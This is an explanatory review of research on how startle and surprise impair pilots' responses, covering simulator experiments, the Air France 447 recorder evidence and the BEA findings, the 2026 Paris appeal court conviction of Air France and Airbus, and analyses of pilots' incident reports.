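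### A bang just before a decision

In those experiments, the emergency itself was the surprise. Martin and colleagues instead added a startling noise to a routine task to see whether it would disrupt a decision pilots often make. They described the experiment in 2013 and again in *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*.

Eighteen pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 flew an instrument approach by hand in a 737 simulator. In this kind of approach, pilots descend through cloud to a set height called the decision altitude. If they can't see the runway by then, they must go around, which means adding power and climbing away. The researchers set the cloud base 100 feet below the decision altitude so that the pilots would have to go around. When the pilots were 40 feet above the decision altitude, a cargo fire bell rang, followed at once by a loud bang. They later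 flew a second approach in the same weather without the noises, and the researchers compared how much height they lost each time before climbing.

After the bang, five of the 18 pilots performed normally and six reacted slightly late. The other seven, or 39%, performed very poorly, either going around immediately on impulse or reacting after a significant delay. Three pilots descended below 100 feet above the ground, and two of them triggered a "PULL UP" warning from the ground-proximity system. Two pilots landed from badly unstable approaches. The later paper gives the share of pilots with considerable impairment as about one third.

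We can roughly estimate the delays from the heights, because an airliner on a normal approach descends at about 12 feet a second. At that rate, the bell rang about three seconds before the pilot had to decide. If the decision altitude was 200 feet above the runway, as it often is on this kind of approach, a pilot who passed 100 feet was at least eight seconds late in going around. That delay is much longer than a startle reflex, but well within the 30 seconds for which a loud noise can disrupt mental work in the laboratory.

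It's less clear that the noise caused the delays by startling the pilots. Most of them said afterwards that they had felt physical and mental effects, but Kinney points out that the researchers took no physiological measurements. She suggests that the bell may have distracted or confused the pilots, because there was no fire. A pilot who believes there is a fire on board also has a reason to land quickly, which might explain some of the continued descents. Every pilot was going to have to go around within a few seconds anyway, so an immediate go-around is a fairly mild failure.

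The size of the effect varied widely between pilots, and neither age nor flying hours predicted it. Experience gave no protection in Casner's experiment either. Chen and colleagues found that experienced pilots were slowed less on the number task, but they measured spare capacity, which may improve with practice even if the first reaction to a shock does not.

### Engine failures and stalls in a light aircraft

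Kinney's own experiments used less experienced people and an ordinary computer simulator, but they are useful because she recorded heart rate, pupil size and eye movements during two quite different emergencies. Participants sat in a stationary fibreglass cabin and flew a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engined aeroplane, over New Zealand.

Kinney began with university students who had almost no flying experience. Only 21 of the 40 could complete a basic flight within the permitted number of attempts. After three flights to learn the controls, these 21 practised both emergencies with notice, and one crashed in the engine failure. When the engine failed without notice on a later flight, 14 crashed. The students' average heart rate was 83 beats a minute in both engine failures, and only slightly lower on an uneventful flight, so there was no sign that those who crashed had been startled.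 She thinks many of the students, who were taking part for course credit, may not have cared much about the outcome.

The main study used 22 general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military. Their experience ranged from 15 to 2,050 hours. Before one flight, they were told that the engine would fail after take-off. On another flight, it failed without notice as they followed a lake towards Queenstown. For the announced stall, they climbed to a safe height and stalled the aeroplane themselves, as in normal training. The unannounced stall came at 500 feet after take-off, when a strong headwind suddenly disappeared. The wind change set off the stall horn for only 13 of the pilots, and Kinney left the others out of the stall results.

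| Measure | Engine failure, announced | Engine failure, unannounced | Stall, announced | Stall, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above an uneventful flight (beats per minute) | 4.5 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Share of time looking at the flight display | 6.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Main errors | No crashes | 10 of 22 crashed or tried to land on water | None | 5 of 13 did not lower the nose; 4 of 13 reduced power |

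When the engine failed without notice, the pilots' hearts beat faster and they looked less at their instruments. In the unannounced stall, their heart rate hardly rose, but they looked at the instruments almost four times as much as in the practice stall. Kinney concludes that the pilots recognised the engine failure at once and that stress then narrowed their attention. She thinks they did not recognise the stall and were searching for an explanation. They looked more at the satellite navigation map and the engine gauges, which are little help in a stall, and many told her afterwards that the event had confused them.

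If Kinney is right, both accounts in the previous section may be correct, but for different emergencies. The unannounced stall is particularly good evidence for Landman's account, because pilots made serious errors with little sign of fear. If they had been badly startled, their heart rates should have risen more than in a practice stall, but they rose less.

The evidence about the engine failure is weaker. Kinney compares the rise of 9 beats a minute with the effect of a sudden loud noise in other studies. But she averaged heart rate over the whole minute after the failure, and startle ends within a few seconds, so the figure may largely reflect the work of finding somewhere to land. Any demanding flying can raise heart rate. The heart rates of Landman's pilots rose by about 14 beats a minute in both stalls, including the one they expected.

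A simpler explanation for where the pilots looked is that flying schools teach them to look outside for a landing site after an engine failure, and sites were harder to find beside the lake than on the flat grassland of the announced failure. The harder terrain may also explain many of the crashes. The pilots who crashed did not look at the instruments significantly less than those who landed safely. Their heart rates averaged about 5 beats per minute lower, but that difference was not significant either. With only about ten pilots in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

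The time pilots took to close the throttle depended less on the terrain. A pilot should close it after an engine failure so that a sudden surge of power does not upset the glide. The 12 pilots available for comparison took an average of 2.7 seconds with notice and 3.4 seconds without, a difference that was not significant. Six of 19 pilots never closed the throttle, and the number was the same whether or not they expected the failure. That looks more like a gap in their training than an effect of surprise.

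Kinney later published the pilot study with her supervisor, David O'Hare. In *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan*, O'Hare told PsyPost that real events "can present in confusing ways" however often pilots rehearse. The stall results support this claim better than the engine-failure results do. In a practice stall, the pilot raises the nose and waits for the horn, already knowing that a stall is coming. In the wind-shear stall, the horn was the first clue, and more than a third of the pilots who could have heard it did not lower the nose.

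### Unheard, unrecognised or disbelieved

A pilot may not notice a horn sounding in the cockpit. People absorbed in a demanding task can miss a sound that is easily loud enough to hear, a failure psychologists call inattentional deafness.

An observer may not be able to tell whether a pilot missed a warning or disbelieved it. A pilot who missed it has no new evidence, so is not surprised and has no reason to change frame. A pilot who disbelieved it noticed that it conflicted with the current frame and kept the frame, rightly or wrongly. Kinney's pilots may have been in a third position, hearing the horn clearly without connecting it to a stall.

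Experimenters can separate these possibilities by recording where pilots look and questioning them straight afterwards. A pilot who missed the warning should keep the same gaze pattern and be unable to recall the sound. One who doubted it might check the airspeed and nose angle, then explain in questioning why they thought it was false. A pilot who heard it but didn't recognise it is likely to search more widely. Asking pilots to press a button whenever they hear an alarm would measure detection directly, but it would also warn them to expect alarms.

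The wide search in Kinney's study fits a failure of recognition best. It doesn't prove that the pilots heard the horn, because the change in wind also disturbed the aeroplane, and that alone could have made them look at the instruments. Kinney did not ask the pilots when they had recognised the stall, which she lists as a limitation of the study. The horn may also have lost its meaning for the students because they had often set it off by clumsy handling during training and may have come to hear it as a routine nuisance.

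The best remedy depends on why pilots fail to respond to a warning. If they miss it, designers can make it louder or add a signal for another sense, such as a shaking control column. If they think it is false, they need a quick way to check it, because a louder alarm won't convince them and might also startle them. If they hear it but can't identify it, a recorded voice that names the problem may help, or practice with the warning in unfamiliar situations.

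### How the methods may bias the results

Pilots in a simulator expect trouble, which probably makes the effect of surprise look smaller than it is. The pilots in Schroeder's and Landman's experiments had also practised stall recoveries earlier in the session, whereas an airline pilot may not have practised one for months. Surprise still had an effect in both experiments.

Landman's cover story may have had the opposite effect. Besides leaving the stall unannounced, the researchers gave the pilots a false expectation and drew their eyes away at a critical moment. At least one pilot said that believing a new part of the experiment had begun took them out of "performance mode". Many surprises on real flights are milder, so the result is a reasonable estimate for a pilot who is both misled and distracted, but probably too high for unexpected events in general.

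The effect of the absence of danger is harder to assess. If fear causes much of the harm, as Martin argues, simulators will underestimate the harm, perhaps badly. But people may also try less hard when nothing is at stake, which could increase errors in both the announced and unannounced versions and leave the difference between them roughly unchanged. The students' steady heart rates suggest that low motivation is a problem with volunteers who don't fly. It is less likely among airline pilots, who are used to treating a simulator session as a test.

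The order of the tests can bias the results in either direction. Martin's pilots flew the startling approach first, so they were more practised by the time they flew the quiet one, which would exaggerate the harm done by the noise. Kinney's students practised the announced emergencies before the unannounced ones, which would have hidden some of the effect of surprise. Kinney randomised the order of her pilots' flights, which should prevent a consistent bias, although with 22 people some imbalance can remain by chance. Landman and colleagues handled the problem best by balancing the order and then checking whether it affected the results.

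In Kinney's experiments, the differences between the announced and unannounced versions are a greater concern than their order. Landing beside a lake is harder than landing on a plain, and a stall caused by wind at 500 feet is a different problem from one the pilot sets up at a safe height. These differences probably inflate the apparent effect of surprise on crashes. Kinney says that height lost and recovery time cannot be compared between the two stalls.

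Small samples make all of the figures imprecise. In Martin's experiment, 7 of 18 pilots were badly impaired, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 64% for the true rate. For the 5 of Kinney's 13 pilots who did not lower the nose, the interval is about 14% to 68%. Researchers and journals also tend to give more attention to striking results, which are more likely to be overestimates in small studies, although small samples alone don't bias results in a particular direction. Kinney also compared the time spent on ten parts of the display, so a few of her significant differences may be due to chance.

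The experiments are hard to pool because they use different emergencies and different definitions of a good response. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, that a formal meta-analysis of the field was not possible, so there is no reliable average for how many seconds surprise adds to a response or how many pilots it impairs. The evidence that surprise does some harm is much stronger, because the harm appears in experiments with different weaknesses, including Landman's, in which the same pilots flew the same stall both expected and unexpected, in a balanced order.

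Landman's and Kinney's pilots also flew alone, and Casner's had a partner who waited for instructions. In an airliner, the pilot monitoring may be less surprised than the pilot flying, in which case these experiments overstate how often a crew would fail. But if the same warning surprises both pilots, the second may offer little protection.

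## Air France 447: what the recorders show

Volunteers in a simulator know they are safe, and many have flown without a real partner. On 1 June 2009, two co-pilots flying Air France 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost their speed readings at night over the Atlantic. The aeroplane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The most detailed account is the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The BEA is the French bureau that investigates air accidents to improve safety, not to assign blame. The recorders, which search teams recovered from the ocean floor 23 months after the crash, contained about 1,300 kinds of flight data and two hours of cockpit sound. To interpret the crew's behaviour, the BEA formed a group of pilots, a cognitive scientist, a doctor and its own investigators.

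The recorders did not store the airspeed shown on the pilot flying's own display, the weather radar picture or anything about where the pilots looked. There is also no record of physical signs of startle, such as a racing pulse or a flinch. We know exactly how the pilots moved the controls and what they said, but we have to infer most of what they saw, heard and believed.

### A worried pilot and an absent captain

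The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit for a planned rest at about 2:02 a.m. (UTC). The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 hours, 807 of them on this type of aeroplane. The pilot monitoring, in the left-hand seat, was 37 and had 6,547 hours, 4,479 of them on the type. Before the pilot monitoring joined them, the captain had implied that the less experienced pilot flying would deputise for him. The BEA thinks this weakened the crew. The pilot monitoring soon took the lead, although neither man had formally handed over command.

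The route crossed a belt of storms near the equator. The pilot flying repeatedly brought up the storms, wanted to climb above the cloud and warned the cabin crew of turbulence. The BEA noted some anxiety in his insistence and found that the captain did not respond to it. In the last minutes before the emergency, the cockpit smelled of ozone, which the pilot flying did not seem to recognise, and ice crystals were audible. At about 2:08, the pilot monitoring suggested turning 12 degrees left, probably to avoid storm cells on the radar.

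But the turbulence was light, and nobody mentioned that ice might block the speed probes. In Landman's terms, the crew's frame was a routine crossing of bad weather. The pilot flying was expecting trouble, but not from the speed probes.

### From the disconnection to the sea

When an A330 pilot flies by hand, computers convert sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In their usual mode, called normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the angle at which the wing stalls, even if the pilot pulls back hard. When the measured speeds suddenly dropped, the computers switched to alternate law, which on this flight did not have that protection.

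| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and moves the sidestick left and back, which raises the nose. |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 2:10:16 | The pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds". The pilot flying also remarks on the speed display at about this time. The nose is rising to 11 degrees. |
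| 2:10:18–2:10:25 | The pilot monitoring reads out fault messages in a disorganised way. He then notices the climb and asks several times for a descent. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full power and raises the nose. |
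| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays are working and agree on 185 knots. The aeroplane soon reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet. |
| 2:11:37 | The pilot monitoring takes control, and the pilot flying almost immediately takes it back. Neither announces the change clearly. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, with the aeroplane at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. |
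| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose somewhat, and the stall warning restarts. |
| About 2:13:47 | Both pilots move their sidesticks at once. The pilot flying says "go ahead you have the controls". |
| 2:14:17 | The ground-proximity warning sounds. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end, with the nose 16 degrees up. |

The original failure was short. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right-hand display for at most 61. All three were correct for more than half a minute before the captain returned, but the crew did not regain their understanding of the situation. The engines and control surfaces worked normally throughout.

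The pilots needed to do little to keep the aeroplane safe in the first few seconds. In alternate law, an A330 stays close to level flight without any forward or backward movement of the sidestick, although the pilot has to keep the wings level. The engines were turning at 84% of their reference speed, and level flight needed about 95%, so without more thrust the aeroplane would gradually have slowed down. The expected response was to hold a safe nose angle, set the power and begin the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

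The pilot flying climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. No airliner can sustain such a climb at that height on engine power alone, so the aeroplane lost speed as it rose. As it slowed, it needed a greater angle of attack to stay up, and it was stalling within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting.

### The first pull on the sidestick

The BEA attributes part of this to startle, but its analysis is more limited than the popular story that a pilot panicked and pulled back until the aircraft hit the sea.

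Taking manual control was the normal trained response to the alarm. The aeroplane then rolled 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds, with no input from either pilot. The pilot flying overcorrected and kept the roll going with large side-to-side inputs. Alternate law also made roll control more direct than he was used to.

The pilot may also have had a reason to raise the nose. It had dropped by about 2 degrees just before the autopilot disconnected, and the faulty pressure readings made the displayed altitude fall by about 300 feet. A pilot who saw this would naturally want to climb back to cruising altitude. But the BEA calls the pilot's inputs abrupt and excessive, and says that "the startle effect and the emotional shock" can explain their size. It adds that a lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude and the unfamiliar control law made the effect worse.

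The BEA's wording leaves it unclear whether the pilot was startled, surprised or both. He was certainly surprised, since the disconnection came without notice and its cause was not apparent. He may also have been startled, because the alarm was sudden and loud. In Martin's account, the pilot's earlier worry about the storms would have strengthened the startle. This is a reasonable explanation of the first pull, but the data cannot confirm it. A calm pilot with no high-altitude practice might also have overcontrolled the aeroplane, though perhaps less violently.

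The nose took ten seconds to rise to 11 degrees, several times longer than the startle reflex lasts. The after-effects of startle could have impaired the pilot's control during those seconds, since startled people in laboratory experiments took up to ten seconds to return to normal on tracking tasks. The after-effects could also have made it harder for him to think for most of the 46 seconds before the sustained stall warning, but they are a poor explanation for what he was doing two or three minutes later.

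The BEA similarly finds the excessive first reaction fairly easy to understand, but says "the same is not true for the persistence of this input". It also lists "poor management of the startle effect" among the factors that weakened cooperation between the co-pilots. This claim is harder to check, because the co-pilots shared out the work sensibly at first, with one flying and the other dealing with the failure. Cooperation broke down as neither explained what he was trying to do, which could have been due to stress, confusion or too much work.

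### Why the nose stayed up

Investigators could rule out two mechanical explanations. The pilot's seat was correctly adjusted for his build, so an awkward position was unlikely to have made him pull. When he tested the controls before take-off, moving the sidestick sideways did not also move it backwards.

That left several psychological explanations. The pilot may have been so occupied with the roll that he neglected the nose angle. He may have been carrying out, perhaps without realising it, the climb he had wanted before the emergency. He may have been drawn to the clear sky above the cloud, or turbulence may have masked the effect of his inputs. The BEA can't choose between these because he never said what he was aiming for. The recordings contain clearer evidence for some of its other explanations.

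#### Guidance that pointed upwards

The flight director is a pair of green bars on the main display that show a pilot where to steer the aeroplane. When the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and autothrust switched off and stayed off. The bars also disappeared, but they reappeared automatically whenever the system had usable data again, which made them look trustworthy.

Four seconds before the sustained stall warning, the flight director bars returned with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot had announced the change of target. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably followed the bars because he believed they would take him back to cruising height. During the warning, he kept the nose close to the horizontal bar and, on average, slightly above it. His inputs had also matched the bar earlier, when it briefly indicated a lower nose.

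The flight director bars at times suggested a nose angle of about 12.5 degrees, which was also the angle pilots memorised for a stall warning just after take-off. The pilot may have remembered the number but forgotten that it applied only near the ground. The crew never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which includes turning the flight director off.

#### Fear of flying too fast

An airliner at high altitude can fly too fast as well as too slowly, and some of the pilot's actions make sense if he thought he was going too fast. He reduced power a few seconds before the sustained stall warning began. After it had sounded for 51 seconds, he said "I have the impression we have speed" and pulled the power back to idle. He later tried to extend the speedbrakes.

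He had some reason to believe this. The fault messages gave a maximum speed but no minimum. In normal cruise, the red band marking excessive speed is only about ten knots above the current speed on the display, while the low-speed limit is about 30 knots below it and barely visible. The shaking, or buffet, of a stalling aeroplane may also have misled him. Pilots had learned to associate buffet with both overspeed and stall, although an A330 produces it only near a stall.

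But he had also selected full power when the sustained warning began, which would be a strange response to excessive speed. The BEA concludes that he mixed actions suited to both problems. He seems more likely to have moved between partial frames than to have held a single wrong frame throughout.

#### A failure without a name

The A330 has a central screen that lists faults and the actions they require. The flight control computers had a check for several blocked speed probes, and it detected the blockage. But the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law. The pilots received no message that the computers had rejected the speed readings.

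The pilot monitoring looked for help on the screen that listed the failures, as he had been trained to do. The messages kept changing as he read them, which took up time and attention while the aeroplane climbed. The co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude and without any fault messages. A long list of failures therefore looked quite unlike the problem they had rehearsed. Both had noticed that the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

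The pilot monitoring then switched the source of the data on his colleague's display, probably to give him a working airspeed. The original source was about to recover, so the switch kept the wrong speed on the display for longer. When it didn't help, he asked, "What is that?" He seems to have run out of ideas, and calling the captain became his priority.

#### An alarm over everything else

An altitude alert, a musical chord that plays when an aeroplane leaves its selected height, also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the sustained stall warning, including 31 seconds without a break.

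One of the pilots may have tried to silence the altitude alert. After about 27 seconds, someone pressed an illuminated amber button, but only the unlit button beside it could cancel the alert. The alert was accurate, since the aeroplane had left its altitude, but by then it probably did more to mask other sounds than to inform the crew.

#### Sidesticks that move separately

The pilot monitoring could not easily see how the pilot flying was moving the other sidestick, and he could not see the horizon at night in cloud. But he noticed the climb from the instruments, and his requests to descend led the pilot flying to lower the nose from over 10 degrees to about 6.

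The BEA considers these requests imprecise, because they did not specify a height or nose angle, but sufficient for the moment. The pilot monitoring probably took the lower nose as a sign that his colleague would finish the correction, and went back to looking for the fault while the aeroplane was still climbing.

#### Little practice at high altitude

The co-pilots had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. They could not learn from those exercises how little margin there is at cruising altitude, or how an unexpected warning feels. Neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude.

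The aeroplane's behaviour helped the pilots less than they might have expected. On a conventional airliner, a pilot who holds height as the speed falls has to pull back harder and harder, and can feel the stall approaching. An A330 in alternate law doesn't require this extra pull. During the sustained warning, Flight 447's adjustable tailplane also moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up within about a minute, and stayed there until impact.

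The captain had been resting and missed the disconnection, so his response is a rough test of whether the shock of it was to blame. He did not identify the stall either, although the BEA believes he must have felt the buffet and heard the stall warning as he approached the cockpit, and he could see that the nose was about 15 degrees up. The test is only rough because he had not seen the climb, two alarms were competing with the voices in the cockpit, and the co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control and "tried everything". He may also have been alarmed by what he found. Even so, his response shows that a pilot could misunderstand what was happening by the end without having been startled by the disconnection.

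### A stall warning that stopped when the stall got worse

Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning by name. The altitude alert and the workload may have kept them from taking it in. Experiments on unheard warnings show that this can happen, but we have no eye-tracking or later interviews to test whether it happened here. The pilot flying selected full power just after the sustained warning began, which suggests that he noticed it, since more power was part of the low-altitude response he had learned. He may instead have been reversing the power reduction he had made four seconds earlier.

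If the pilots heard the stall warning, they had several reasons to doubt it. The first warning sounded only briefly. The pilot flying's inputs should have made it last several seconds, but the computers ignore the angle-of-attack sensors when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The iced probes were giving false speeds below that limit, so the blockage that had disconnected the autopilot also cut the warning short. The pilot monitoring asked "What is that?", which the BEA thinks may have referred to this warning. If he believed that normal law still protected the aeroplane from stalling, a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

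Most other crews who heard the stall warning after losing their speed readings in cruise also considered it irrelevant. Turbulence can briefly set it off in alternate law, and a brief warning does not by itself mean that the flight is in danger. The BEA therefore thinks other pilots would probably have ignored the first warning too.

The sustained stall warning was genuine, but little else confirmed it. The red and black strip that normally marks the stall speed on the speed display had disappeared because the computers could no longer calculate that speed. The aeroplane did not display angle of attack. The flight director was showing a nose-up command, and the pilot flying may have been worried about excessive speed. He asked "I'm in TOGA, right?", meaning full power. If he expected full power to stop the warning, he might have trusted the warning even less when it continued.

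As the stall deepened, the air met the probes at such a steep angle that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, although the ice had gone. Under the 60-knot rule, the computers again rejected the angle-of-attack readings. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, just as the captain came back, although the angle of attack was more than 40 degrees.

For the rest of the descent, the pilot's actions often had the reverse of their normal effect on the warning. When he lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots and the warning restarted, but it stopped when he raised the nose. At least twice, he pulled back when the warning restarted, and it stopped.

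In the earlier example of successful reframing, the warning stops when the pilot lowers the nose, which confirms the new frame. Flight 447's crew got the opposite signal, and a pilot trying to interpret it could reasonably have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake. There is no evidence that the pilot flying consciously reasoned this way, but the warning would have been misleading even to someone thinking calmly.

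The reversal began about 100 seconds after the disconnection, when the wing had already stalled, so it cannot explain how the aeroplane entered the stall, though it may help explain why nobody completed a recovery.

### Which responses were late, wrong or absent

The crew's failures were of different kinds, and some of their responses were correct.

| Expected response | What the crew did | Result |
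|---|---|---|
| Take manual control | The pilot flying did so at once | Correct |
| Keep the aeroplane level | He raised the nose and climbed about 3,000 feet | Wrong |
| Notice the loss of speed readings | Both co-pilots mentioned it after about 11 seconds | Correct |
| Begin the unreliable-airspeed procedure | Neither co-pilot called for it | Absent |
| Notice and correct the climb | The pilot monitoring asked for a descent after reading the fault messages; the pilot flying only reduced the climb | Late and incomplete |
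| Lower the nose at the brief stall warning | The pilot flying barely reacted | Absent |
| Lower the nose at the sustained stall warning | He selected full power and raised the nose | Wrong |
| Recover from the full stall | He made some nose-down inputs, but no valid angle of attack was below 35 degrees | Late and incomplete |
| Identify the stall | None of the three pilots did so aloud | Absent |

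Startle is most plausible as a cause of the events in the second row. It is a weaker explanation for the crew's failure to use the emergency manoeuvre, because other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also failed to use it. In the later rows, the pilots faced a problem that they never understood, which fits Landman's account better than it fits a brief shock. But their fear must have been growing as the aeroplane fell, so we can't tell from the recordings how much was due to losing their frame and how much to stress that may have prevented them from finding a new one.

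### The dispute in the French courts

French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023, the trial court acquitted both companies, finding acts of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

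On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal of Air France and Airbus, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred" (quoted in AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026).

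The Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus: it provided no message in the first seconds of the failure to explain it, did not introduce a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident, underestimated the danger of the failure, and did not inform airlines adequately. The court also found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and made too little use of reports from its own crews, who had encountered similar icing in 2008 and 2009. It held that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible.

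Nothing in this list refers to startle or surprise. The court reasoned that better information, procedures and training would have let the crew respond properly. It expressly rejected the defence argument that the pilots' faults alone caused the crash.

Both companies deny criminal liability and have blamed pilot error. Airbus (2026) objects that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions in those proceedings. Air France says that courts had twice ruled out its liability. Its representative Pascal Weil told the appeal court that the airline could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary", according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Insurance Journal's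 *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that, according to a lawyer for the families, another full trial was possible if that court faulted the verdict.

The BEA's and the court's accounts differ in emphasis but overlap considerably, although the same article describes a gulf between the BEA's focus on the pilots and the court's wider chain of causes. The BEA also criticised the missing fault message, the lack of high-altitude training and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. The two differ more clearly on whether the crew could still have recovered. The court cites experts who thought the aeroplane was recoverable at 35,000 feet, while the BEA believed it was doubtless too late by the time the captain returned, at about that height.

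In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomes the ruling as recognition that isolated human error did not cause the crash. A finding of criminal responsibility does not explain why the pilot pulled back, because an airline can be at fault for poor training whether its pilots were startled, confused or both.

The court's claim that better preparation would have enabled the crew to respond properly is also hard to test. It is plausible, especially for a message naming the fault, which would have spared the pilot monitoring much of his search. But in Schroeder's experiment, most pilots failed to apply the correct procedure in a surprise stall soon after training. Better training might have made a recovery more likely, but not certain.

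## What pilots report about surprising warnings

Investigators could not ask the pilots of Air France 447 what they had believed, but they had accounts from other crews who had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely. The BEA compared the reports and statements of crews from seventeen such events. It also studied thirteen events on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, for which it had both crew reports and recorded flight data. Only two events appear in both sets.

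### Crews who lost their speed readings and landed

The crews in the seventeen events found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Some said that so many warnings made it difficult to choose a procedure. Others took the procedure's title literally. They had no doubt that their speeds were wrong, so a procedure for "unreliable" speeds did not seem to apply. Crews noticed the stall warning and were surprised by it, and many thought it was inconsistent with everything else they could see.

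In these respects Air France 447's crew was typical, but its flight path was not, as the thirteen events with recorded data show.

| | Thirteen comparable events | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected | In all 13 | Yes |
| Longest continuous loss of a speed reading | 3 minutes 20 seconds | At most 61 seconds |
| Stall warning | In 9 | Yes |
| Memory items for unreliable airspeed | No sign of them in any | Not carried out |
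| Height | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents | Climbed about 3,000 feet |

The pilots flying in these events concentrated on the flight path. They kept the nose at about its normal cruising angle or descended to gain a safety margin. Five crews descended deliberately, one of them by 3,500 feet.

The pilots did less with the engines. When autothrust disconnects by itself, the engines stay at their last setting until a pilot moves the thrust levers. This happened in ten of the events, and in five of them the setting stayed locked for more than a minute. Locked thrust is safe if the engines are near cruise power, but the BEA warns that it may not be if power was low when autothrust disconnected, as it was on Flight 447.

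Air France's manual required the memory items only if the false speeds put the flight in danger, so a crew in steady level flight could reasonably decide to skip them. That crew was still supposed to work through the longer written procedure, but the BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews did. Four of them had not identified the problem as unreliable airspeed.

These events are good evidence that surprise alone is not enough to cause a crash, since one surprised crew landing safely is enough to establish this. Everyone who gave a statement had survived, which doesn't affect that conclusion. But it would make the statements a poor guide to how often such failures end in a crash, because crews that died could not report.

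The safe landings also don't rule out that surprise impaired these crews. An A330 in alternate law stays close to level flight by itself, so the recording might look much the same whether a pilot froze for half a minute or calmly decided to leave the controls alone.

Another case suggests that even a violent first reaction need not be fatal. In November 2003, ice blocked at least two speed probes on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the sidestick would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. Their inputs set off the stall warning several times, and they responded by pushing the nose down hard. Over four minutes, the nose reached 13 degrees up and the forces on the aeroplane ranged from slightly below zero to almost twice normal gravity, but its height varied by less than 600 feet.

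The TAM pilots began much as the pilot of Flight 447 did, then lowered the nose when the warning sounded. They may have understood that they were near a stall, or reacted to the warning without thinking. We don't know, because the BEA had no report from the crew. It left the case out of the thirteen cases for the same reason.

Turbulence set off most of the stall warnings in the thirteen events, and only one warning followed a distinct movement of the controls. All five deliberate descents came after a stall warning, so some crews may have descended in response. Other crews may have doubted the warning, but doubt is much less dangerous when a pilot is holding the nose steady than when a pilot is raising it.

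### Startle and surprise in voluntary reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System holds a much larger collection of pilots' accounts, though they cover every kind of incident. It has gathered voluntary, confidential reports from people in US aviation since 1976. Rivera and colleagues searched its reports on airline and commuter flights from January 1994 to December 2013 for words beginning with "startl" or "surpri". They then read the results and discarded those about passengers, mechanics or equipment.

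| Reports | "Startle" | "Surprise" |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the word | 181 | 1,736 |
| Used it of the pilots during a flight | 134 | 902 |
| Used it in the researchers' sense | 49 | 902 |

In the 49 true startle reports, the pilot either described a protective reaction or had a task interrupted by something intense. In one, a balloon four or five feet across passed about 50 feet from the nose, and the captain yelled and ducked. In the other 85 reports, "startled" probably meant "surprised". If we count those 85 as surprise, surprise reports outnumber startle reports by about 20 to 1.

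The true ratio is probably lower. A few of the surprise reports also described a sudden, intense stimulus, but the researchers counted these only as surprise. One person did all the coding, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed. People also use "surprised" for very mild events, and a one-second flinch is easy to forget or leave out of a written account. These problems are unlikely to reverse a difference this large, so surprise is very likely still the more common of the two among reported events.

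None of the 49 startle reports described a bad outcome, such as a loss of control. Rivera and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the surprising nature of events, rather than the startle reflex, affects safety, but the evidence is weak.

Even a random sample of 49 with no bad outcomes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The search also did not cover accident reports.

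In *Evaluating Startle, Surprise, and Distraction*, the same group (Talone, Rivera and colleagues, 2015) later searched the accident database of the US National Transportation Safety Board for the same years. They found 56 reports that mentioned distraction, 26 that mentioned surprise and 4 that mentioned startle. The order matches the voluntary reports, but these are raw word counts, and some of the mentions may refer to air traffic controllers or cabin crew.

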